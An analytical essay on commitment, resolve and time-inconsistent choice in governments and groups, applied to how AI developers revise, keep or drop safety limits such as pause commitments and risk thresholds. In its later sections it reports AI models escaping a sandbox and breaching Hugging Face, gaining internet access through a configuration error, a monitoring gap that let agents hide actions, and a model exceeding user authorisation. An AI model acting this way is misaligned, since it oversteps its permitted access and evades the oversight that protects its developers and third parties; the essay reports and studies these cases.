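People who understand the government's position will not believe the announcement. If they expect 1% inflation, the government's best choice is 1.5%, and if they expect 1.5%, its best choice is 1.75%. Its best choice matches their expectation only when they expect 2%. Unemployment is then back at 6%, so the inflation brings no benefit.

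The government uses the same formula throughout, so its tastes have not changed. Before people agree their wages, a credible promise of zero inflation keeps the inflation they expect low. Afterwards their expectations are fixed, so the government no longer has that reason to choose zero. In Kavka's toxin puzzle, too, the benefit comes before the act.

Kydland and Prescott call it "discretion" when policymakers do whatever is best given the current situation, which is how an agent who accepts separability chooses. They call the resulting policy "consistent". It corresponds to sophisticated choice, because each policymaker does the best he can given how his successors will choose. They stress that he takes the whole future into account. The result is still poor, because nothing makes later policymakers consider how the public's forecasts of their decisions affect what people do now.

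A resolute government can cut the loss from 8 to 4, but only if the public knows it is resolute. If the public distrusts it and it keeps its word anyway, the loss is 16, the worst result in the table. The potential addict's resolve, by contrast, works whether or not anyone else believes in it.

Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, points out that the problem arises even if all households are identical and the government wants only their good. It arises only if people's present choices depend on the policy they expect and those choices affect others. She adds that the households' interests are less aligned than they seem. In her model of inflation, each household would like a high wage for itself and lower wages for everyone else.

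Reputation can replace a binding promise if the situation repeats. In the example, breaking its word gains the government 2 this year. If the public then never trusts it again, the government loses an extra 4 in every later year. It will therefore keep its word if it gives each year at least a third of the weight of the year before. The government then prefers to keep its promise at every date, so it isn't being resolute. A government that expects to lose the next election may give later years much less weight.

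Reputation also requires the public to see what the government does. Stokey compares a central bank that fixes its exchange rate with one that sets the growth of the money supply. The public can see at once if the first bank breaks its promise, but can judge the second only by inflation. Because inflation also depends on luck, the second bank may lose its reputation without having done anything wrong. She describes work by Andrew Atkeson and Patrick Kehoe showing that a bank that cannot commit itself may prefer to fix the exchange rate for this reason, even if inflation then fluctuates somewhat more.

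### Groups whose members differ in patience

Kydland and Prescott assumed a single agreed objective, which few boards or cabinets have. Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, studied groups whose members differ in how heavily they discount the future. They made the following assumptions:

- The members choose one stream of benefits for all of them, such as a budget for each year.
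- Each member discounts at his own constant rate, so nobody would reverse a plan if he decided alone.
- The group gives every stream a score and prefers the higher one.
- If all members prefer one stream to another, so does the group.

Jackson and Yariv prove that such a group can rank streams consistently over time only if it discounts at the rate of one of its members. If no two members share a rate, the group must follow that member's preferences entirely, which makes him a dictator in the economists' sense. The theorem holds only when there are more than two periods, because with two the group could use the average of its members' discount factors.

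Their example is a household of two people, Constantine and Patience. Constantine multiplies the value of a benefit by 0.5 for each day of delay, and Patience multiplies it by 0.8. The household adds the two values for each option and chooses the option with the larger total.

| Option | Value to Constantine | Value to Patience | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 today | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 15 tomorrow | 7.5 | 12 | 19.5 |
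| 10 tomorrow | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| 15 the day after tomorrow | 3.75 | 9.6 | 13.35 |

Today they would take 10 at once rather than wait a day for 15. If both options are a day further off, they plan to wait, but when tomorrow comes, they will face the choice in the first two rows and take the 10. Neither has changed their mind, since Constantine always wanted the 10 and Patience always wanted to wait. The plan changes because Constantine cares so little about distant benefits that Patience's preference dominates the total, but his counts for more as the benefits get closer. A group that adds up its members' values in this way is present-biased, although none of its members is.

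Voting does not solve the problem. Jackson and Yariv give an example of three voters with discount factors of 0, 1/2 and 1, which can be put as a choice among three budgets:

| Budget | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Value to the first voter (0) | Value to the second (1/2) | Value to the third (1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 17.5 | 30 |
| Late | 11 | 4 | 16 | 11 | 17 | 31 |
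| Early | 12 | 4 | 13 | 12 | 17.25 | 29 |

The late budget beats the steady one by two votes to one, the early budget beats the late one, and the steady budget beats the early one. Each budget loses to another, so the board has no best plan to follow resolutely, and whoever sets the order of the votes can determine the outcome.

Jackson and Yariv's theorem is about how a group ranks its options, but a group can act against its ranking. Constantine and Patience could agree today to wait tomorrow, and then wait even though taking the 10 has the higher total, which would make them resolute in the sense of willpower.

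Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, describe a group that would not need willpower. They argue that Jackson and Yariv's notion of consistency includes an extra requirement, that the group must judge the future in the same way whatever the date. A group that drops this requirement can be consistent without a dictator. To do so, it has to fix a starting date and then multiply each member's weight by that member's discount factor in every period. Tomorrow, Constantine's values would count for 0.5 and Patience's for 0.8. Taking the 10 would score 13 and waiting would score 13.35, the same as today, so the household would wait.

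The drawback is that the impatient member gradually loses influence. Constantine starts with half the weight but has 38% after one day and 9% after five. Millner and Heal think this can be fair when the group stays the same. In their example, the twins Ada and Bertha inherit equal sums at sixty. Ada spends hers quickly and Bertha saves. A planner who ignored the past and still gave the twins equal weight ten years later would transfer some of Bertha's savings to Ada. Most people would object that Ada has already had her share.

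They treat successive groups differently. When each generation decides how much of a nation's oil to extract, it will probably follow its own views and give no weight to a starting date before its members were born. A partnership that keeps the same five partners is like the twins. A hospital board with three-year terms is more like the nation with oil, and its new members may see no reason to accept less influence because of how patient their predecessors were.

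The evidence that people deciding for a group are inconsistent is weaker than it looks. Jackson and Yariv asked laboratory subjects to choose on behalf of people with different discount rates. Three quarters of the subjects showed present bias, and fewer than 2% were consistent. Millner and Heal object that each subject chose once between fixed streams and never revisited an earlier plan, so the experiment could not show whether anyone would have abandoned a plan.

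### Whom a constitution binds

When a group's members change, the people who have to keep a rule may not be the people who made it. In *Ulysses and the Sirens*, Elster interpreted some democratic institutions, including independent central banks and regular elections, as devices by which a society binds itself. He later rejected much of this view. The part of his *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) on constitutions opens with the view he came to doubt. It quotes Spinoza, who compared kings and the judges they tell to disregard unlawful royal commands with Ulysses and his crew.

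In his article *Ulises revisitado*, Elster describes his change of mind as self-criticism. The Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip had told him that people in politics never try to bind themselves, only others. Elster thinks this goes too far but is closer to the truth than the idea that constitutions are essentially acts of self-binding.

His first example is the French constitution of 1791. In 1789, Louis XVI had gathered troops around Versailles, where the constituent assembly was meeting, and later ordered a regiment to march on Paris. The assembly then barred the executive from bringing troops within about 59 kilometres of the legislature without its consent. The king had no part in making this rule, so the assembly was binding him, not itself.

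A less obvious case is a constituent assembly that protects property by a simple majority but requires two thirds of a later legislature to remove the protection. Elster gives three reasons why this need not be self-binding. First, the majority also binds the minority that voted against it. Second, if few people can vote, the assembly's majority may represent a minority of the population and may want to restrict the poorer voters who will come later. Third, even if everyone can vote, a 51% majority that expects to shrink can, while it still has the votes, require its opponents to reach 67%.

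Elster also argues that, apart from international bodies such as the International Monetary Fund, a society has nothing outside itself to hold it to its commitments. By contrast, someone who inherits money can buy a certificate that he can't cash for a year, and the bank will refuse him if he changes his mind. Constitutions usually make change difficult rather than impossible, and people can always act outside them. This objection applies less to a company or a hospital, which can make a contract with an outsider or submit to a regulator.

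He does accept some cases of real self-binding. Hungary's constituent assembly of 1989–90 created a constitutional court with the power to strike down parliament's own laws. In 1992 the Czech constituent parliament barred the government from running the central bank, which counts as self-binding if the same majority forms the government. To classify a rule, we need to know who made it and whose choices it restricts. An outgoing board that entrenches its policy just before new owners take over is more like the 51% majority than like Ulysses.

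### Inherited commitments

A defender of the analogy can reply that an institution is more than its current members. A company still owes the money its previous directors borrowed, and new directors accept its debts and its charter along with their posts. Many institutions also have a stated purpose that outlasts their members, so a new board can ask whether an old limit still serves that purpose.

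Holmes (1988), in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, asks why a framework ratified two centuries ago should have such power over the living. According to the summary on adambrown.info, he answers that a constitution can strengthen democracy as well as restrict it. When later generations accept the constitution they inherit, they protect the procedures they use to deliberate. A parliament that had to settle its voting rules before every vote would struggle to decide other matters.

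The comparison with debt supports only part of the reply. A lender has a claim on the company whatever its new directors think. But if a board set a limit for itself without promising it to anyone, no outsider has a similar claim when its successors drop the limit. A general purpose may not determine the limit either, since "relieving suffering" could support accepting a 1% or a 3% risk of death from an operation. Citizens, unlike directors, mostly do not choose to join their state.

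Inheritance is more convincing when the later members could change the rule but keep it for their own reasons. Elster notes that an institution can survive for different reasons from those that created it, citing the changing justifications for having two chambers of parliament. A limit that began as one faction's attempt to control another can become a shared commitment if the other faction wins power and leaves it in place. Elster's argument shows that we cannot hold later members to a rule on the ground that they made it, though they may still have good reason to keep it.

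An institution can therefore be resolute if its officers carry out an inherited plan that they have the power to drop and would not now choose. Suppose most members of the hospital board would accept a 3% risk if they were setting the limit for the first time. They leave it at 1% because the hospital adopted that limit and no new fact counts against it. These members still have to refrain from acting on their own preference, as a resolute person does. The institution can make this restraint easier or rely on it less.

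### Standing rules and the burden of proof

The mildest arrangement is a standing rule that the plan holds by default. The old limit stays until someone proposes a change and wins a vote, so the board doesn't set a new one at each review. Like Holton's resolutions, this works by keeping the question closed. It is a form of resolve because the majority that has to keep the limit could repeal it at any time. Kydland and Prescott recommend simple, easily understood rules, so that everyone notices when a policymaker departs from them.

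A default takes away little flexibility when someone is paying attention, but a rule can survive through neglect. If the painkiller that patients relied on runs out, the board may go on refusing operations that its predecessors would have approved, because nobody has put the matter on the agenda. Regular reviews reduce this risk, but each one also gives the board a chance to drift. And a default that a simple majority can overturn does not stabilize the three voters' choice of budget, since two of them will always prefer some alternative to the budget in force.

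A stronger arrangement places the burden of proof on those who want a change. The board could require them to name new evidence or a change in stakes that would have persuaded the people who set the limit. If the board judges whether they have done so, it still relies on resolve, because a majority that wants the higher limit can declare the test met. The arrangement is binding if the charter requires a two-thirds vote, an outside body's consent or a waiting period, and a simple majority can't remove that requirement.

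Waiting periods are suited to preventing reversals that happen when a temptation comes close. If Constantine and Patience's decisions took effect only a day later, they would always be choosing between the last two rows of their table, and would always wait. Kydland and Prescott suggest that Congress could pass rules for monetary and fiscal policy that take effect only after two years. The public would then see any change coming, so the government could not surprise it with inflation and would have no reason to depart from an inflation rate of zero. In Norway, one parliament has to propose a constitutional amendment and a later one has to adopt it. Elster says that such rules can counter inconsistency over time even though nobody adopted them for that purpose.

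Stokey adds that a hard-to-change rule limits the damage misguided, greedy or short-sighted people can do when they hold office. This reason has nothing to do with changing preferences.

But the same obstacles stop good changes. Suppose that of every ten proposals to raise a hospital's limit, six are justified and four result from drift, and that a strict burden of proof blocks two of the justified proposals and three of the others. The burden is then worth having only if three bad changes would do more harm than two good ones would do good. Kydland and Prescott would allow exceptions for emergencies, but an exception gives people who want a change a reason to claim an emergency. Very rigid rules can also provoke people to break them. Elster quotes Alexis de Tocqueville, who served on the French constitutional committee of 1848 and thought it less dangerous to make orderly change easy than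 to try to make a form of government last forever.

### Officers appointed for their attachment to the plan

An institution can also entrust the plan to someone who does not share the temptation. In 1985 the economist Kenneth Rogoff proposed that society appoint a "conservative" central banker, who dislikes inflation more than society does, and let that person set monetary policy.

To see what this costs, suppose that after people agree their wages, an unforeseen event raises or lowers unemployment by two points, with equal chances. Whoever controls inflation sees the event and can respond. A banker who gives inflation three times the weight that society gives it will produce less inflation than the government would, but he will also do less for the unemployed in a bad year. The table judges each arrangement by society's own measure of loss:

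| Who or what determines inflation | Average inflation | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| The government, free to choose each year | 2% | 10.0 |
| A banker who gives inflation three times the weight | 0.67% | 6.9 |
| A rule of zero inflation, whatever happens | 0% | 8.0 |
| A trusted plan for zero inflation on average, with a set response to each event | 0% | 6.0 |

The best arrangement is a plan that contains its own exceptions, if people trust the government to follow it. The banker comes second, and does better than the rigid rule because he still responds to events. Rogoff concluded that society should not in general choose someone who cares only about inflation. If the events moved unemployment by three points instead of two, the average loss would be 13 under the rigid rule, worse than the 12.5 from leaving the government free.

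The banker needs no resolve, because he is doing what he prefers. His appointment binds the government if it cannot overrule or dismiss him. If it can, the arrangement depends on the government's resolve. In a bad year, the government will want to take over even though the banker is doing what it appointed him to do. If unemployment is pushed up by two points, for example, his policy produces a loss of 13.6 by society's measure, which the government could cut to 10.9 by taking over.

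A hospital could similarly give a safety officer a veto over new operations and let only an outside regulator dismiss her. She might refuse some operations that the board would be right to approve, just as the banker does too little in a bad year. The board also has to judge how committed she is to the limit before appointing her, and she may become less committed once she depends on colleagues who want to operate. When she retires, a board that no longer wants anyone like her may choose her successor.

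## AI developers that expect to accept more risk

An AI developer can become less committed to an old safety limit in the same ways as a hospital board, but it may put far more people at risk. Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, have both published, and later revised, rules about when they would hold a model back.

### An invented developer

The developer and figures in this example are invented. The company has finished a new model and can abstain from deploying it, deploy it to a limited group of customers, or deploy it broadly. Limited deployment brings a benefit of 10 and a 0.1% risk of a serious harm. Broad deployment brings a benefit of 30 and a 2% risk of the same harm. Abstaining brings neither benefit nor risk.

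At first the developer counts the harm as 2,000. It foresees that after some months of limited deployment it will depend on the income and be used to the risk, and will then count the same harm as only 500. The value of an option is its benefit minus the risk multiplied by the weight of the harm:

| Option | Value at first | Value later |
|---|---|---|
| Limited deployment | 10 − (0.1% × 2,000) = 8 | 10 − (0.1% × 500) = 9.5 |
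| Broad deployment | 30 − (2% × 2,000) = −10 | 30 − (2% × 500) = 20 |
| Abstaining | 0 | 0 |

The decision tree has the same shape as the potential addict's. At n0 the developer abstains or begins a limited deployment, and at n1 it keeps the deployment limited or expands it. The naive developer begins, intending to stay limited, and then expands, which is worth −10 by the standard it started with. The sophisticated developer foresees the expansion, so it compares −10 with 0 and abstains. The resolute developer begins, stays limited and gets 8, although by then it would rather expand. (If it would otherwise have abstained, it also meets Gauthier's condition, since at n1 it still prefers limited deployment to never having started.)

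The sophisticated developer would pay up to 8 to bind itself, for example by giving a regulator the power to forbid the expansion. The naive developer would pay nothing, although binding itself would save it 18. To deter expansion, a fine would have to exceed 10.5, the developer's gain at n1 from moving from 9.5 to 20.

If the developer is unsure of its resolve, let p be the chance that it will hold. Starting is better than abstaining if

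8p − 10(1 − p) > 0

which is true when p is above 5/9, or about 56%. A developer that puts p at 90% expects 6.2 from starting, so it would pay no more than 1.8 for binding. If its true chance is 50%, it should not start at all without binding, and its overconfidence has led it to turn down a constraint worth 8.

The developer prefers broad deployment to limited deployment only if the risk is below (30 − 8)/2,000, or 1.1%, at first and (30 − 9.5)/500, or 4.1%, later. The estimated risk is 2%, so the developer switches from preferring limited deployment to preferring broad deployment without learning anything.

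New evidence could lead to the same decision. If a good study cuts the estimated risk of broad deployment to 0.5%, broad deployment is worth 20 by the first standard, so the developer should expand even if its standard has not changed. A developer whose standard has drifted would value broad deployment at 20 without any study, so an outsider faces the same difficulty as with the hospital's limit.

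Competition changes the calculation at n0. Suppose that rivals are going ahead with similar models, and that a developer that abstains loses its influence over how the industry handles them, so that abstaining is worth −12. The sophisticated developer now starts, even though it knows it will expand, because −10 is better than −12. It makes the same moves as the naive developer, and differs only in what it predicts it will do and in how much it would give up to be bound. Binding is now worth more to it than before, up to 18, because without it the developer expects to end up with −10 rather than 0.

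This argument assumes that the developer avoids the loss of 12 by taking part. If rivals will do the same damage whatever it does, 12 must be subtracted from the value of every option. Abstaining is then worth −12, limited deployment −4 and broad deployment −22, so the sophisticated developer abstains again. A company that cites its rivals as a reason to continue therefore has to show that its taking part improves the outcome.

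### Telling the explanations apart

Real developers do not publish weights like these. Outsiders can see that a company has revised a rule, paused training or withheld a model, but they have to infer why. At least five explanations are possible, and more than one can apply to the same decision.

| Explanation | What the developer did | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Naive planning | It expected to keep a rule and dropped it when keeping it became costly | Early forecasts that it would comply, and no later facts that would have persuaded the people who wrote the rule |
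| Foresight | It predicted that it would not keep a rule and planned around this | Written predictions of its own conduct, or payment for outside constraints |
| Resolve | It kept a rule that it would by then rather have dropped | Records showing that it could have gone ahead and wanted to |
| Learning | It changed its estimate of the risk but not its limit | A new result that justifies the decision under the old limit too |
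| Outside pressure | It responded to rivals, investors or governments | A change of conduct when the pressure changed and the evidence about risk did not |

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The company's announcement of version 3.0 (Anthropic, 2026) describes the original as a set of if-then commitments. If a model passed a certain level of capability, such as being able to help someone create biological weapons, the company had to introduce stricter safeguards. It defined in detail the safeguards it expected to need soon and left later ones largely undefined. According to the original wording quoted by PC Gamer, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the safeguards are not ready.

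Keeping the promise depended on Anthropic's own resolve, because Anthropic wrote the policy, judged whether a model had reached a threshold, and could amend the text. It had also warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Some outsiders nevertheless understood the policy as binding the company's future choices.

Anthropic removed the pause commitment in version 3.0, in February 2026. According to Semafor, a board member defended the new approach as more flexible than "tying [ourselves] to the mast". GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company did not lower any existing safeguards, but turned some planned ones into recommendations for the whole industry. One of these is Security Level 4, a demanding standard from the research organisation RAND. The new policy also requires Anthropic to publish a report on its models' risks every three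 to six months, with review by outside experts in some circumstances.

Anthropic gives three reasons for the change. First, the thresholds proved hard to apply because its models came close to some without clearly crossing them. For example, its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests do not show that it is high. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Second, governments acted slowly and turned their attention to competitiveness and growth. Third, one company may be unable to build the strictest safeguards alone. RAND judges that its highest security standard is not currently achievable and will probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" in a statement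 to Business Insider, Firstpost reports.

Anthropic learned from its trouble with the thresholds that it could not measure the danger well, but it did not learn that the danger was smaller. Poor measurement is a reason to write a better test or, as Anthropic says it did, to treat an unclear result as if the model had crossed the threshold, but it isn't a reason to stop promising a pause.

Anthropic says it recognised in 2023 that it probably couldn't build some of the later safeguards alone, and hoped that governments would be helping by the time it needed them. It was wrong about governments, but wrongly predicting what others will do is not naive choice. The old policy was to pause if help did not come, which a company can always do, however hard the safeguards are to build. So if Anthropic ever meant to pause in these conditions, it must have changed its mind by 2026 about how much it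 was willing to lose by pausing or how much good a pause would do.

Whether the people who wrote the promise would have accepted the revision, had they known how rivals and governments would behave, depends on the purpose of the promise. If they promised to pause so that Anthropic itself would never create an unacceptable danger, the conduct of rivals is no reason to withdraw the promise. If they wanted to reduce the danger from the whole industry, a pause might achieve little while others continued. GovAI reports that the company now makes an argument of the second kind, because it thinks falling behind would be bad for safety.

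Anthropic, like the invented developer with a loss of 12 to avoid, therefore has to show that the industry is safer with it at the front. It can point out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of Anthropic's first, and that California, New York and the European Union now require developers to publish safety frameworks. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that a company that races to the front to set a good example also makes its rivals race, which is not worth it if the example is inadequate. Neither side can observe what the industry would have done without Anthropic.

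In 2026 Anthropic acted much like a sophisticated agent when it saw that it would probably not carry out its plan at the higher levels of capability and withdrew the plan before reaching them. But a fully sophisticated company would have made this prediction in 2023 and considered it when deciding whether to build such models at all. Internal documents from that time could show which kind of planner Anthropic was. If its leaders expected to pause even while rivals went ahead, they misjudged themselves, as a naive agent does. If they expected to drop the promise under competition, they predicted correctly, and the remaining complaint is that they did not make this clear enough to people who relied on the promise.

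Much of the criticism comes from those people. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider safety promises from any AI developer worthless. As with the government that promised low inflation, a developer that intends to keep its next promise will benefit less from making it if nobody believes it.

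There is still a good case for the revision. Anthropic could have kept the old wording and defined the missing safeguards so loosely that it would always comply, but it rejected this option because it would have defeated the policy's purpose. It announced the change openly before any pause fell due, while outsiders could still respond. Leaving in place a promise it no longer expected to keep would have misled employees and governments for longer. These points justify telling the truth about the commitment, but they do not show that Anthropic was right to become unwilling to keep it.

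The new policy replaces some commitments with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public, nonbinding goals on which Anthropic grades itself. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes the outcome of one of them. In February 2026 the company set itself the goal of finding ways around its own safeguards against chemical and biological misuse at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for finding weaknesses. It was moderately confident of succeeding by January 2027, and it reports that it did so in October 2026 with an automated system. This is evidence of competence and honest record-keeping, but not of resolve, because nothing suggests that Anthropic would by then have preferred to drop the goal. Meeting a goal that had become burdensome would be better evidence of resolve.

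### OpenAI's exception for rivals

When OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework, its policy for severe risks, it added a provision under which it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and still keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the provision, including from Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risks.

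A developer that uses such a clause is still following its plan, provided that the conditions hold. OpenAI anticipated a pressure that Anthropic later gave as a reason for changing its policy. Outsiders can also hold OpenAI to the clause, since relaxing safeguards quietly would breach it. But OpenAI decides whether the conditions hold without needing anyone else to agree, and a company that wants to relax its safeguards has a motive to find that the landscape has changed.

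The condition about overall risk also permits more than it appears to, because a limit on what each company adds does not limit the total. In the invented example, suppose a rival has already made most of the danger unavoidable, so that broad deployment adds only 0.5% to the risk instead of 2%. Broad deployment is then worth 20 by the original standard, and the developer can expand without any drift. But if five companies reason this way in turn, together they add about 2.5%, although any one of them would have refused to create a 2% risk by itself.

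If OpenAI invokes the clause, it will be useful to compare its safeguards with its own earlier ones as well as its rival's, and to see whether it restores the earlier ones when the rival improves. A company that loosened its rules only in response to pressure should tighten them once the pressure has gone, whereas one whose standard has drifted will find reasons to keep them loose.

### From "very low" to "low"

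Anthropic described the risk from misalignment, meaning the risk that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, as "very low" for Claude Opus 5 and as "low" for its successor, Opus 5.5. These words describe the company's estimate of the risk, not the most risk it would accept, so the change does not show that Anthropic has become more tolerant of risk. Releasing a model that it considered riskier shows only that its limit is at least as high as its estimate for that model. If the invented developer called a 0.1% risk very low and a 0.5% risk low, it could accept both under its original limit of 1.1% for broad deployment.

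The change in wording is mild evidence against a bias towards justifying release, because a company with that bias would be more likely to find that the risk was falling. Anthropic reported a rise and released the model anyway. Both an honest developer with an unchanged limit above "low" and a developer that had just raised its limit would do this. Telling them apart would require the range of probabilities behind each word and a statement, written before the test results came in, of the worst rating at which Anthropic would still release a model.

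A developer can revise its thresholds as well as its estimates. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updates to two thresholds since the previous report, one for the automation of AI research and the other for novel biological and chemical weapons. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had access to unpublished data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agrees that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

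Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) traces what followed. The threshold concerns AI assistance doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. Anthropic wrote in the prospectus for its planned public share sale that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. On 9 November, it judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this judgment uncertain. The next day, it amended the prospectus to say it had determined that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about where the company's research is going.

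Anthropic based its determination on a forecast, whereas a company whose standard was slipping would probably have waited for proof that it had crossed a threshold. This suggests foresight, but the determination also came five days after METR published its findings, and a company selling shares has legal reasons to disclose such things. Drafts from before METR's publication would show whether Anthropic was already moving towards the same conclusion. Comparing its July models with the threshold from before the update would show whether the revision had delayed the warning.

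Outsiders can check only part of this. According to thezvi's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated in a separate study that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. METR also judged that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from other developers. That reason may be sound commercially and even for safety, but everyone else has to rely on METR's judgement about whether the company applied its own standard.

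### Pauses after an incident

In 2026 OpenAI stopped work that it wanted to do, which is a different kind of evidence. In July an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a closed testing environment, and breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that the company had paused its frontier training and moved resources to safety. The company also began to rewrite its Preparedness Framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), and introduced monitoring that added about 20% in computing overhead.

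A second pause followed in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI set teams of AI agents to break out of their environments, repaired the flaws the agents found, and resumed training on 1 October. The pause lasted 11 days (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses in a review earlier that year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

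Learning is the simplest explanation of both pauses. An escape shows that continuing is riskier than the company thought, so an unchanged standard can require it to stop. How much a pause reveals about the standard depends on how severe the incident was. By its first standard, the invented developer should give up even limited deployment once the risk exceeds 0.5%, since the expected harm then outweighs the benefit of 10. By its later standard, it should continue until the risk reaches 2%. If a severe incident raises the estimate to 3%, the developer will stop under either standard, so the pause is little evidence about drift. If a minor incident raises the estimate to 1%, the developer will stop only if it has kept its first standard, so the pause is stronger evidence that the standard hasn't drifted.

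Outside pressure is harder to rule out, because the first breach was public and had harmed another company. OpenAI has since informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. The best comparison is with incidents that OpenAI discovered itself and could have kept quiet. If it paused as readily after those, it was probably responding to the risk rather than the publicity.

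The case closest to resolute choice is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that the company was shelving the model after internal tests in which it did not reliably stay within what users had authorised. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, presents the decision, along with the training pause, as meeting the company's safety standards. If OpenAI had those standards in place before the tests and gave up revenue it wanted in order to keep to them, it chose resolutely.

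OpenAI's delay may not have required resolve, though. A model that exceeds its instructions can damage customers' systems and bring lawsuits, so the company may have preferred not to sell it. Records of who argued for release, and of what they expected to earn, would show whether OpenAI was tempted to release it. If OpenAI eventually releases the model because it passes the same tests, the company has kept its rule. If the model still fails and OpenAI changes the tests, the delay will look more like a naive developer's good intention.

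### A delay without an incident

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had put off pretraining its next generation of models, the first stage of building them, by at least six weeks, from November to January. No incident had prompted the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him explaining that Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security for these models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* adds that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January, and that it has used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models.

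Anthropic was applying a new standard rather than keeping an old one, so this wasn't resolute choice. It looks more like the reverse of drift, as if the developer in the example had begun to count the harm as more than 2,000. A theory that developers simply accept more risk over time has to explain why one of them raised its requirements nine months after withdrawing its promise to pause. One possible explanation is that Anthropic had learned something, since METR had found earlier in November that AI was speeding up the company's research. Another is that a six-week delay is a much smaller sacrifice than the open-ended pause in the old policy, though Amodei calls the delay very substantial because American companies are seldom more than a few months apart.

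Some readers doubted that the delay set Anthropic back. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks on the next stage of their training anyway. Another replied that someone would be tempted to expose a false claim on this scale. Comparing a training schedule written before the decision with a record of how Anthropic used its computers in November and December would settle the question. Outside evaluators working inside the company could do this without publishing either document.

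Anthropic had also sold shares to the public on 19 November. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes the pressure on the company to keep its values while satisfying Wall Street. Like the hospital's dependence on income, new shareholders are a foreseeable cause of a higher risk tolerance. Anthropic announced a delay within two weeks of the sale, so the new shareholders had not yet stopped it from delaying releases. The delay is little evidence of what the company will do if its share price falls for a year.

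Amodei himself prefers to cite Anthropic's expensive decisions as evidence. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, records an exchange in which the critic Nathan Calvin listed actions that seemed to conflict with the company's mission, including withdrawing its unilateral commitments and making deals for $500 billion of computing power. Amodei answered with a list of sacrifices, such as aggressively filtering biological topics, delaying Anthropic's Mythos model and refusing to sell to Chinese-owned companies. The blogger accepts that these were expensive but suspects that other considerations left Anthropic little choice in several cases. A sacrifice shows resolve only if the company could have avoided it and would have liked to, so a list of sacrifices can't settle the dispute by itself.

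### Limits for everyone and a promise to stop

Amodei also announced that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, although he recommends that the law require 60 to 90 days. As in version 3.0, the company does less alone than it thinks all developers should do together. If rivals are the real reason for the shorter period, Anthropic should welcome the longer one once it applies to all developers. If it resisted then, that would suggest that its own tolerance for risk had risen.

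On the same day, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures grows, and that OpenAI complained that it has to make major decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. OpenAI said its September pause had a "real competitive cost".

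A developer can raise its limit on capability without tolerating more risk. If better safeguards cut the danger of a more capable model from 2% to 0.5%, the developer can allow it under the old standard. But its growing confidence may come from familiarity rather than better evidence. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, OpenAI's proposal includes no initial limit, no one to verify compliance and no penalty. Without an initial limit, nobody could later show that OpenAI had raised it too soon.

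Amodei goes further and wants public agencies or licensed third parties to be able to block the training or deployment of a model. That would bind Anthropic, so his support might show foresight. But a law would also bind Anthropic's competitors, which raises Elster's doubt about whether constitutions are really self-binding. A developer would show foresight more clearly by accepting a veto over only its own models. Evaluators inside a company make departures from a rule easier to notice, but they can't prevent them without a veto.

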